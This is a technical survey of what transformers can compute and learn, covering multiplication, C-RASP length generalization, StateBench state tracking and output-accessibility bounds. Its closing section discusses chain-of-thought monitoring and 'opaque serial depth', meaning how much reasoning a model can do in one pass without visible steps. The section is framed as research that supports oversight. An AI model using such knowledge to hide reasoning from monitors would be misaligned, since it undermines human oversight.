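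To find the fourth digit from the right in 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the model needs the products 8×5, 3×1, 3×0 and 1×5, which add up to 48, and the carry of 1 from the previous column. The total is 49, so the digit is 9. The carry depends on every column to the right of this digit, so the digit depends on ten of the sixteen products of two digits.

With ordinary training, the model soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. The loss on those four digits stopped falling, even though it was the only loss left to reduce. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although far better settings exist.

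In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at one of the positions. The second layer then collects the products needed for the next digit of the answer. A linear formula could recover the running total (49 in the example) from this model's vectors much more accurately than from the failed model's. Bai and colleagues therefore added a second objective to ordinary training, which was to predict the running total at each digit of the answer. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps in its training data.

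The hint works only because people already know how to multiply, so it isn't a general remedy. Size may also matter more than the 12-layer result suggests, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the failure to the layout of the input. A transformer receives the digits in a single line, which puts digits that belong together far apart. In a two-dimensional grid of partial products, each step involves only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. If that is right, the failure has as much to do with how people chose to lay out the input as with gradient descent.

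Learning one task can also slow down learning another. Barcelo and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and four heads on two simple languages. In one, every string is a sequence written twice, such as abcabc, so the model has to copy. In the other, every letter appears twice in a row, as in aabbcc. The transformers learned each language quickly on its own. When trained on a mix of the two, with a token at the start of each string to identify the task, they still learned the doubled letters very quickly but took about eight times as long to learn copying. Lack of expressive power can't explain the slowdown, because the same network eventually learned both tasks. It also learned them much faster if it first trained for a while on copying alone.

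Once the network had learned pairing, its loss on that task stayed near zero for the rest of training, so gradient descent was searching only weights that did pairing for ones that could also copy. Predicting the next letter in the pairing task requires only the current letter and whether its position is odd or even, so early training may weaken the attention heads that copying needs. The researchers hadn't tested this guess, or whether the delay would persist with training settings tuned for each task.

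*Sandbox for the Blackbox* (Liu, Makkuva and Lee) proves that training can get stuck for one very small model, a one-layer transformer that predicts a random string of 0s and 1s. The next bit is a 1 half the time after a 0, but only 20% of the time after a 1. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.62, and one layer is enough to do this. But if the model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into predictions, as many models do, the loss has a local minimum at which the model ignores the current bit. There it always gives a 1 a probability of 38%, the overall share of 1s, and the loss is 0.67. Training from the usual random starting weights ends up at this minimum. With two separate matrices, the same point is no longer a minimum, and training gets past it.

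### Shortcuts that break on longer inputs

Training may also find a solution that works on the training examples but fails elsewhere. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies this for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time and look up the next state in a table. A transformer has far fewer layers than its input has symbols, so it needs a shortcut. Combining neighbouring steps in pairs, as with the five cups, works for any automaton but takes about log₂ *n* layers for *n* symbols.

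For a large family of automata, there are shortcuts whose number of layers doesn't grow with the input at all. As Liu and colleagues explain, these rest on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which breaks each such automaton into simple parts of two kinds:

- A counter that starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. Parity is the simplest one. An attention head averages the bits, and the feed-forward part turns the average into a remainder.
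- A memory that holds the latest command, like a light switch with the commands "on", "off" and "do nothing". An attention head puts all its weight on the latest "on" or "off".

The five cups lie outside this family, as they must if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

The parity counter shows how a shortcut can fail. Suppose the training strings have at most 50 ones. The feed-forward part must turn the counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on into alternating 0s and 1s, so its graph is a zigzag with a turn at every count, and each turn takes a hidden unit. A network with just enough units for 50 ones has no turns after that, so its output keeps falling in a straight line, and it labels strings with 51, 52 and 53 ones all as even.

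In the experiments, gradient descent found shallow shortcuts. The trained models were almost perfect on inputs like those in training but unreliable on different ones. It is surprising that training finds shortcuts at all, because related search problems are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### C-RASP and the hypothesis about length

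Researchers have come closest to predicting what training will find in their work on length generalization, a model's ability to correctly handle inputs longer than any in its training data. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on the tasks that simple programs in a restricted version of RASP can do. Huang, Yang and colleagues made the conjecture precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), using C-RASP, the counting language.

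A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines. At every position, each line computes either a whole number or true or false. A line can do one of these things:

- check which token is at the position
- combine true-or-false values with AND and NOT
- count the positions so far at which some true-or-false value is true
- add or subtract two counts, or choose between them
- compare two counts

Huang and colleagues also allow two limited uses of position. A line may check whether the position is, say, odd or a multiple of three, and a count may cover only positions at a fixed short distance. This program checks whether brackets balance:

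```
opens(i)    := number of j ≤ i where token(j) is "("
closes(i)   := number of j ≤ i where token(j) is ")"
bad(i)      := closes(i) > opens(i)
bads(i)     := number of j ≤ i where bad(j)
balanced(i) := bads(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

The answer is the value of `balanced` at the last position. For "())(", the last position has two opening and two closing brackets, but `bad` was true at the third position, so `bads` is 1 and the answer is no. The program has the same five lines for a string of any length.

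To compute parity, a program must check whether the number of 1s is even. One line can check for 0, and others can check for 2 or 4, but a fixed list of lines can't check for every even number. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, even with the two uses of position.

They also proved that transformers limited in this way can't copy arbitrary strings. For an input of *n* tokens, the number of bits such a transformer can carry from the first half to the second is at most log *n* times a constant that depends on the network. For 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, while copying 1,000 random bits requires carrying all 1,000. Copying is easy if no token occurs twice in the string, because the model can find the earlier copy of the current token and output the token after it. If tokens repeat, as in *abac*, the model also has to know which *a* it has reached.

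A theorem about an idealized learner provides the link to training. For each length *n*, the learner is given the right answer for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks almost the simplest transformer that fits them all. "Simple" means few layers and heads, low precision, small weights, and little attention that depends only on distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then from some length on, the learner's choice is right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens. The learner's preference for simplicity then caps the complexity of its choices, which leaves only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include these failures, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem doesn't give the required length.

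Huang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with ordinary training on eight algorithmic tasks and on 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, chose the training settings that worked well up to 100, and measured success on inputs of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four, which include the light switch. A head can find the latest command, as in the shortcut above, but doing so at any distance requires using position in a way that C-RASP doesn't allow. All of these tasks are in TC0, so membership in that circuit class could not have predicted which ones the transformers would fail on.

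Later work has mostly supported the hypothesis. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses it to explain why transformers keep making occasional mistakes on the light switch. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for transformers that generate text, and uses an extension, C*-RASP, that has a similar guarantee for an idealized learner.

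There is also an apparent counterexample, which *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain. The task is parity for strings with at most 50 ones. C-RASP can express it by checking whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 50. The hypothesis therefore predicts success, but trained transformers fail.

Their explanation is that the number of training examples needed depends on the length of the program. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they proved that this number grows at most exponentially with the program's length, whereas the earlier bound was an exponential of an exponential. If two programs behave differently, they do so on some string with a short compressed description, such as "*a* a thousand times, then *b*", so a learner can identify the right program by checking all the strings with short descriptions.

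The list for parity has 26 entries for up to 50 ones, and its length grows in proportion to the limit. Checking for more than 50 ones takes one comparison, and the number 50 has six binary digits. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the limit for parity, but only polynomially with the threshold for counting. In the experiments, transformers generalized almost perfectly on the counting task and failed on bounded parity at moderate limits. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the bound is only an upper limit and parity might need fewer examples. No such bound is available for C-RASP as a whole. Andy Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute from a program's size how long the training strings need to be.

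### From "expressible" to "how many examples"

Other researchers have tried to calculate from a program how many training examples a network needs to learn it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hypothetical training method called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, over and over, until the network gets every training example right. Nobody trains models this way, but there is evidence that deep networks generalize largely because good solutions take up a large share of the possible weights, and guess and check also favours solutions that take up a larger share.

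Suppose a small network, the teacher, can run the C-RASP program. A larger network, the student, can contain a copy of it. Some of the student's weights must then have particular values, so that they reproduce the teacher and keep everything else from interfering, but the rest can be anything. The fewer weights the copy fixes, the likelier a random draw is to contain it. If the copy fixes *M* weights, each of which can take *Q* values, then this many examples are enough for an error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

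*N* = (*M* ln *Q* + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

For the bracket task, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a program with seven operations. Suppose the teacher has seven layers and vectors of 20 numbers, and the student has 12 layers and vectors of 512. Copying the teacher into the student then fixes 471,360 weights, a few percent of the student's total. With 8-bit weights, 99% accuracy and 99% confidence, the formula gives 261 million strings.

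That is probably far more than training needs, since transformers learn this task easily. How the bound grows is more informative. Doubling the student's width roughly doubles the bound, whereas a bound based on all the student's weights would quadruple. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran no experiments, and their theorem assumes that the test strings come from the same source as the training strings, so it doesn't cover longer strings.

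*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) considers the number and length of training examples together, for transformers with fixed precision and no position vectors. Li and Cotterell showed that such a transformer behaves like a machine that never returns to a state it has left. A machine that compares the trained network with the correct one has the same property. If this comparison machine can change state at most *C* times, two networks that agree on all strings of up to *C* tokens agree on every string. If the training strings are shorter than *C* tokens, the networks may differ only on longer strings, and no number of such examples can rule that out.

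Strings just longer than *C* can reveal a difference but rarely do. In a random string over a two-letter alphabet, each token advances the comparison machine with probability at least one half, until it can't advance any further. This gives the following figures for *C* = 10. The last two columns are multiples of the number of strings that would be enough if every string advanced the machine as far as it can go.

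| Length of training strings | Share certain to go all the way (at least) | Strings needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 30 | 98% | 1.02 | 31 |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 40 |

Using 20 tokens per string instead of 10 cuts the total text by a factor of about 300. Strings longer than 30 tokens are a waste.

Henry and colleagues then trained transformers in the ordinary way and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. One task was to check whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared yet. Larger alphabets required longer training strings and more of them, and lengthening the strings greatly reduced the number needed, as the theory predicts. Network size mattered less than in the theory. The constants in the bounds are too large to give a realistic number for any particular model,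 and the experiments include only runs that fitted the training data perfectly.

### Controlling the training data

Measuring how much data a task needs is hard, even in a toy setting. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses a random process that produces either a run of *a*s or a parity string, which has an odd number of *b*s. The usual method is to create many training sets in which the share of parity strings happens to vary, and see how well the models trained on them do. But the two kinds of string have different average lengths, so changing the share also changes the typical length. If a model does badly on parity, the cause may be too few parity strings, the change in length, or the task itself.

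Snæbjarnarson and colleagues developed a sampling method that sets exactly how many times a chosen feature occurs in a training set, without changing the rest of the process. The results differed from those of the usual method in all three of their experiments, and in the one with larger random automata, the trend reversed. On parity, the transformer's error fell with more examples only up to a point. The error of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

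### What the proofs still contribute

The transformer's plateau on parity supports the theorists who start from the architecture. They accept that training matters, but reply that a proof of impossibility holds for every data set, training schedule and extra objective. The hint about running totals helped with multiplication because suitable weights existed. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no hint could make tracking the five cups work at every length. A working group described by Barcelo and colleagues listed such proofs among the ways theory can help practice, because they save engineers from trying to build the impossible. The proofs still leave far too many tasks, which the theory of learnability narrows down.

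The two lines of work have already partly merged. C-RASP determines which programs exist, a question of expressive power, but people also use it to predict the results of training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' formula calculates the number of examples from a C-RASP program. The tradeoff between length and number rests on Li and Cotterell's proof about what fixed-precision transformers can recognize.

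The C-RASP hypothesis leaves much about multiplication unexplained. Multiplying by 1 copies a string of digits, and the transformers that Huang and colleagues describe can't copy arbitrary strings. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a transformer trained on short products will multiply longer numbers. But the models that Bai and colleagues trained failed even at the length they were trained on, which the hypothesis doesn't address. It also doesn't explain why pairing delays copying, since both are very easy to express.

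The seminar's working group on learnability proposed studying such cases with the networks that theorists build by hand for their proofs. For a single automaton, one can build a transformer with one layer per input symbol, one with about log *n* layers, and often a constant-depth shortcut. Researchers could then change the weights of each slightly and measure how fast the loss rises. The group expected training to favour solutions around which the loss stays low, but thought the data or the starting weights might lead training to a solution that small changes ruin.

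## Whether the proven limits appear in trained models

The objection that real inputs are too short for the proven limits to matter is strongest for large models. Small networks run into the limits in theorists' experiments. But Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues note in *Born a Transformer* (2025) that today's language models have many more layers and vastly more parameters, and are trained on billions of tokens of varied text.

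Huang and colleagues made the objection precise by proving that, for every task in a wide class and every *N*, some transformer gives the right answer on all inputs of up to *N* tokens, using vectors whose length grows no faster than *N*. The class includes every task with a C-RASP program.

Some theorems give the input size beyond which a model must make mistakes. *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for a one-layer linear recurrent network on the two-lookup task *f*(*g*(*x*)). In the proof, one party knows the table *f* and can simulate the layer by sending the other only the combined effect of its part of the text on the memory. This message is one matrix and one vector, or (*d*² + *d*)*p* bits for a memory of *d* numbers with *p* bits each. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, that is 268 million bits, so the proof guarantees mistakes only when the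 table has more than about 11 million entries. If the matrix is diagonal, as in Mamba, the message shrinks to 2*dp* bits and the threshold falls to about 10,000 entries, which a long prompt can hold. The proof covers only one layer, though, and real models have dozens. Zubić and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that a fixed number of layers doesn't help with long chains of lookups.

### Four levels of state tracking

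*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, November 2026) presents StateBench, which tests how well models track variables through a long series of updates. The benchmark sorts tasks into four levels by the kind of update they contain, following Krohn and Rhodes's theorem on breaking automata into simple parts.

| Level (technical name) | Line of code | What the model must do | Designs that can't do the whole level |
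|---|---|---|---|
| Write once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Remember a value that never changes | None of those below |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Find the latest value | Transformers with constant precision, even with extra bits inside the attention sums |
| Self-referring update (soluble) | `x = x + 5` | Add up every change | The same |
| Swap (general finite) | `x, y = y, x` | Respect the order of all changes | Also transformers with logarithmic precision, if TC0 is smaller than NC1 |

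The first level consists of the patterns Li and Cotterell described, in which a machine never returns to a state it has left. Transformers with extra bits only inside the attention sums can do exactly what C-RASP can, and C-RASP has no program for the light switch, an overwriting task. Petty and colleagues proved that, with logarithmic precision, a transformer whose attention averages equally over tied best matches can do every task on the third level. They build a switch from one layer and a counter from eight, then stack them. Nobody knows whether softmax attention with logarithmic precision can also do every task on that level.

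The recurrent design in the study is Gated DeltaNet, which is DeltaNet with an extra factor that lets it forget. If its β may go up to 2, it can do all four levels with fixed precision. If β has to stay between 0 and 1, it can do every overwriting task and, surprisingly, some on the third level. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that such a network can't compute parity, but they assumed that it never rounds its products. Take *k* = (−0.8, 0.6) and β = 1, and round every product to two decimals:

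```
matrix:        | 0.36  0.48 |
               | 0.48  0.64 |

(0.12, 0.15)  →  (0.04 + 0.07, 0.06 + 0.10)  =  (0.11, 0.16)
(0.11, 0.16)  →  (0.04 + 0.08, 0.05 + 0.10)  =  (0.12, 0.15)
```

The memory alternates between two states, which is all that parity requires. With exact arithmetic, applying this matrix a second time changes nothing.

Petty and colleagues build the benchmark by writing the swap version of each problem and deriving the other three from it. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 8, and the program swaps them. The third-level version has *a* = *a* + 5 and *b* = *b* − 5, the second-level version has *a* = 8 and *b* = 3, and the first-level version repeats the starting values. All four versions have the same number of variables and update them at the same positions, so a difference in scores comes from the kind of update.

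The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and from 8 to 64,000 updates. Each is worded six ways, such as code, spreadsheet instructions, or people moving between rooms, and has five possible final states to choose from, one of them correct. Problems with swaps among two or four variables are no harder than those at the third level, for the same reason that four cups are easier than five. The predicted limit on transformers therefore applies only to the problems with 8 or 16 variables.

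### What models trained on the task learned

Petty and colleagues trained six designs, each with 275 million parameters, on problems with 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000.

| Design | First three levels | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without position information | Worse as soon as problems exceed the training length | Not fully learned even at the training length |
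| Transformer with rotary positions, a common way of marking positions | Worse from about 10 times the training length | Not fully learned even at the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Perfect at all lengths | Learned, but worse as soon as problems exceed the training length |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Perfect at all lengths | Learned, and good up to about 10 times the training length |
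| Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet | Nearly perfect at all lengths | Like their recurrent part |

The ranking of the designs fits the theory, since only networks with recurrent layers learned the swaps, but several details don't. Transformers can do every write-once task even with constant precision, and C-RASP can express tasks at that level, so the hypothesis about length predicts that a transformer without position information will handle longer problems. The transformer failed as soon as the problems got longer. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can track any number of swaps with the right weights, but training didn't find them.

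The transformers' trouble with swaps also started too early for the theorem alone to explain it, because combining 256 updates in pairs takes only eight rounds. Petty and colleagues point instead to sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable could change the final answer. Median sensitivity is 0.08 on the first two levels and about 0.75 on the last two. More sensitive swap problems were also harder than less sensitive ones, even for networks that had learned the task.

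### What pretrained and frontier models did

Models trained on general text did much worse than those trained on the task. The study covers two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid, along with smaller models pretrained on the same text. Each model's score at each level is its best over the six wordings. Nearly all the models did well on write-once problems. The two large models got about 90% right on overwriting problems, but their accuracy dropped on longer inputs. Every model scored at chance on swaps, at every length.

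Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers can express all four levels, and much smaller hybrids learned swaps when trained on them, so Olmo Hybrid's failure probably comes from training. Wording also mattered a great deal. Some small models were almost perfect on write-once problems hidden in an essay but close to guessing on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions, though no theorem about architecture distinguishes the two.

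Petty and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had to write out the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the last two fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The theory puts the hard boundary for a single pass between the third and fourth levels, but the frontier models' scores dropped between the second and third, where sensitivity jumps. The single-pass limit also doesn't apply to these models, because they write steps before they answer.

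### Written steps, tools and the length of a reply

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens for its reply. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) drew 30 new StateBench problems for each combination of model and level and limited replies to 16,384 tokens. Lee also tried two remedies. In one, the model could write and run a program. In the other, which the paper proposes, the model listed the updates and a separate program applied them in order.

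| Model, level and input length | Right on its own | Replies that hit the limit | Right with four times the limit and high effort | Right with a code tool | Right when it only lists the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-referring, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | | 30 | 29 |
| Opus 5.5, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-referring, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 30 |
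| GPT-6 Sol, swaps, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-referring, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swaps, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 29 |

Opus finished 17 of its 30 replies on self-referring updates and got all 17 right, so its score reflects the output limit. Sol and Luna nearly always finished but were still wrong, and a much higher limit hardly helped. Lee used different problems from the original frontier tests, so his results don't show how much an output limit affected those tests.

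The same kind of model needed no tools on another task. Lee wrote documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, which is the five-cups problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right by reasoning in text, while four of the ten models he tested got none right. Opus used about 25 reasoning tokens per swap. At that rate, a model limited to 16,384 tokens would run out after about 660 swaps. Sonnet's reasoning grew about ninefold when the number of swaps grew tenfold, close to the linear growth that theory allows for this problem when a model writes out its steps.

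When the updates have a fixed format, an ordinary program can track them without a language model. A short text-matching pattern and a program that applies the swaps solved all of Lee's room documents, taking 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 swaps. Splitting the work across several model calls also helps. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), open models had to evaluate a chain of nested functions in a single call with almost no room to write. They got 88% to 100% right with one function and at most 15% with eight, and did better when each function had its own call.

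So a one-pass theorem can hold for the network inside a product and still be a poor way to predict what the whole product can do. It still helps show which parts of a job need written steps or a tool. But a bound on unlimited inputs can't explain some failures that appear after only a few updates. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B got the result of two updates right in only 3 of Lee's 100 tests.

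### How many outputs a prompt can bring about

Written steps don't remove every limit. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (listed by ICML as *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) asked which token sequences a transformer can produce for at least one prompt if it always writes the most probable next token. They call these sequences accessible.

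The proof counts prompts. A prompt is a list of *m* vectors with *d* numbers each, and the numbers have limited range and precision. If each can take *Q* values, there are *Q*ᵈᵐ different prompts, and each leads to one output. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V*ⁿ sequences of *n* tokens. Some sequences must therefore be out of reach once

*n* > *m* × *d* × log *Q* / log *V*

Suppose the vectors have 1,000 numbers, each with 1,024 possible values (10 bits), and the vocabulary has 32,768 tokens (15 bits each). One prompt vector carries 10,000 bits, enough to pick out any sequence of 666 tokens, and two vectors are enough for 1,333. At 670 tokens, just past the limit for one vector, that vector can make the model produce at most one in 2⁵⁰ of the possible sequences, or about one in 10¹⁵.

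To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models from four families (Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. They then adjusted a few prompt vectors to try to make the model reproduce a target exactly, either a passage from an old book or a string of random tokens. For Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, nearly all attempts succeeded up to a certain target length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. That length rose almost linearly as the number of vectors went from one to five. It was greater for book passages than for random strings, probably because a model can fill in some of the text by itself.

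For seven of the models, the simplest version of the formula gave a slope for this line that was 8 to 20 times the measured value. Accounting for the shape of the region that the model's vectors occupy, and for some tokens being easier to produce than others, reduced this to 5 to 11 times. This is close for a bound that uses so little information about the network. Some of the remaining gap may come from the search, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

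The prompts in this experiment are vectors that needn't correspond to any text. For ordinary text, a simpler counting argument gives a limit. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are only *V*ᵐ prompts of *m* tokens, so they can't produce every sequence of more than *m* tokens. This holds for any program that gives one output per prompt. Meyer and colleagues note that their own bound also applies to any architecture with bounded numbers and finite precision, not only transformers. The bound limits how much information a prompt can carry, but it doesn't identify attention as the bottleneck.

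Unlike the first theorem, a second one relies on how transformers treat their input, and its formula doesn't include the prompt's length. It assumes that a model can't distinguish two prompts if the mix of vectors in them is nearly the same, however long they are. The number of accessible sequences is then finite even if prompts can be any length. But with the numbers in the example, the theorem guarantees inaccessible sequences only at lengths that take more than 3,000 digits to write.

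Meyer and colleagues illustrate this theorem by fine-tuning models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and testing them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% and then collapsed at a length that varied by model. The theorem's bound is far too loose to explain a collapse inside a model's context window. Huang and colleagues' result that C-RASP can't copy strings with repeated tokens is a more plausible explanation.

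An abrupt collapse isn't evidence of a proven limit. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items. Every model whose limit they could determine counted reliably up to some length, then failed within a narrow band. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. They know of no theorem that predicts or forbids counting at any length. Changing the symbol between the items cut one frontier model's limit from 89 to 19, which is hard to explain by a fixed limit of the architecture.

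### Claims about every language model

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no amount of scaling will remove certain failures, including hallucination (confident false statements) and poor use of long texts. Their argument about hallucination rests on theorems that don't involve attention, layers or any other feature of a transformer.

The first theorem is that for any list of models there is a set of correct answers on which every model makes a mistake. Suppose model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, model 2 answers "no" to question 2, and model 3 answers "yes" to question 3. If the correct answers are defined as "no", "yes" and "no", each model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list, and it doesn't depend on the models being neural networks. It builds the correct answers from the models' own replies,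 so it doesn't show that any model must fail on questions whose answers are fixed independently of the models.

The second theorem strengthens this to infinitely many mistakes per model, but the published proof has a slip. It assigns question *k* to model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so each model gets only one question. Assigning the questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof.

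Another theorem uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program answers it correctly in every case, so any model or other software that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong in infinitely many cases. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that may answer "I don't know". The last theorem shows that any learner needs a great many examples to learn many unrelated random facts, but a system that looks the facts up in a database doesn't have to learn them.

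Mohsin and colleagues say that the hallucination results hold for every architecture. The results therefore can't help anyone choose between a transformer and a recurrent network, or guess which tasks the next model will fail.

Some of their claims about long texts follow from the design. In softmax attention, if *n* − 1 tokens all have the same score, another token needs a score ln(*n* − 1) higher to get half of the weight. This gap is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 12.5 for 256,000, which is slow enough growth that a network can still produce it. Other claims concern training, such as the claim that few examples depend on the late positions of a long text.

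### Telling the explanations apart

To find the cause of a failure, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What should remove the failure | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture can't do the task | A different design, more sequential steps, or a tool | More data, fine-tuning, rewording |
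| Training didn't find the weights | Fine-tuning, hints, or a better order of examples | More layers alone |
| The reply was too short | A higher limit on output | Fine-tuning |

Veitsman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters retrieved the token to the right of a given token more easily than the one to its left, and copied forwards more easily than backwards. The C-RASP theory predicts no difference. They then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings up to twice as long. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Accuracy still fell on the longer strings for tasks without a C-RASP program, such as copying strings with repeated tokens, but stayed perfect for tasks with one.

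The larger models showed the same weakness in ordinary use. When they copied meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, nearly every error began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the text. However, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, and they leave open whether these findings matter for models trained on very long texts.

Two other experiments varied depth and came out differently. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that runs its layers in a loop, and tests it on problems in which five people swap objects. After one loop, the model was reliable on objects that changed hands up to twice, and after eight loops, up to nine times. A single-pass model with three times the parameters was reliable only up to three, and it stayed at chance on chains longer than those it had trained on, even with four times as much training. We would expect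 this pattern from an architectural limit.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) measured how many lines of a program a model can follow when each line refers to another. Thirteen models followed between 1.4 and 3.6 lines, and a model with 64 layers followed no more than one with 32. Extra loops didn't help here either. A small fine-tuned addition to the weights did increase the number of lines, so the layers had capacity that the original training hadn't used.

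*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories with trained transformers on 19 tasks and found that predictions of failure were more accurate than predictions of success. Small transformers failed at both of the tasks that TC0 rules out, and learned 8 of the 17 that it allows. C-RASP matched 16 of the 19 results. One of the three tasks it got wrong was looking up what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, which small transformers learned and could also do on longer inputs.

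A theory can also correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. Several theories predict that transformers fail on parity because no suitable weights exist. But the transformers didn't fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that optimization got stuck. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues more generally that practical transformers fall far short of what their architecture can represent.

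One comparison on StateBench does match the boundary between the third and fourth levels. Lee fine-tuned the transformer Olmo 3 on 26,400 problems and compared it with his system, in which a program applies the updates. The fine-tuned transformer did at least as well in 19 of 24 settings with overwriting or self-referring updates, but his system did better in 5 of 6 settings with swaps. His system also used a different base model and learned from the correct reading of every update, whereas the transformer learned only from the final values, so we can't tell whether the architecture caused the difference.

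## How much a model can work out without writing its steps down

People read a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached an answer, and AI companies search it for signs of misbehaviour. The theory gives one reason to expect the written reasoning to include the important steps. A single pass can chain only a limited number of computations together, so a longer chain has to run through tokens that the model writes and reads back. In 2026 several groups worked out how many computations actual models can chain in one pass.

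### Counting the steps in one pass

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before and no intermediate result is readable to a person. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass through the network.

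What counts as a layer varies between architectures, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count smaller operations. Adding, multiplying or comparing two numbers is one step, and so is applying a function to a single number. Operations that don't depend on each other can run in parallel and together count as one step. Adding up *n* numbers two at a time therefore takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. A majority gate in TC0 can take any number of inputs, but each operation here takes at most two, so the depth of a pass grows slowly with the length of the input.

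Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That is 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That is 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

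The total is 9. The same method gives 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The formula for the larger version is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* for *T* tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

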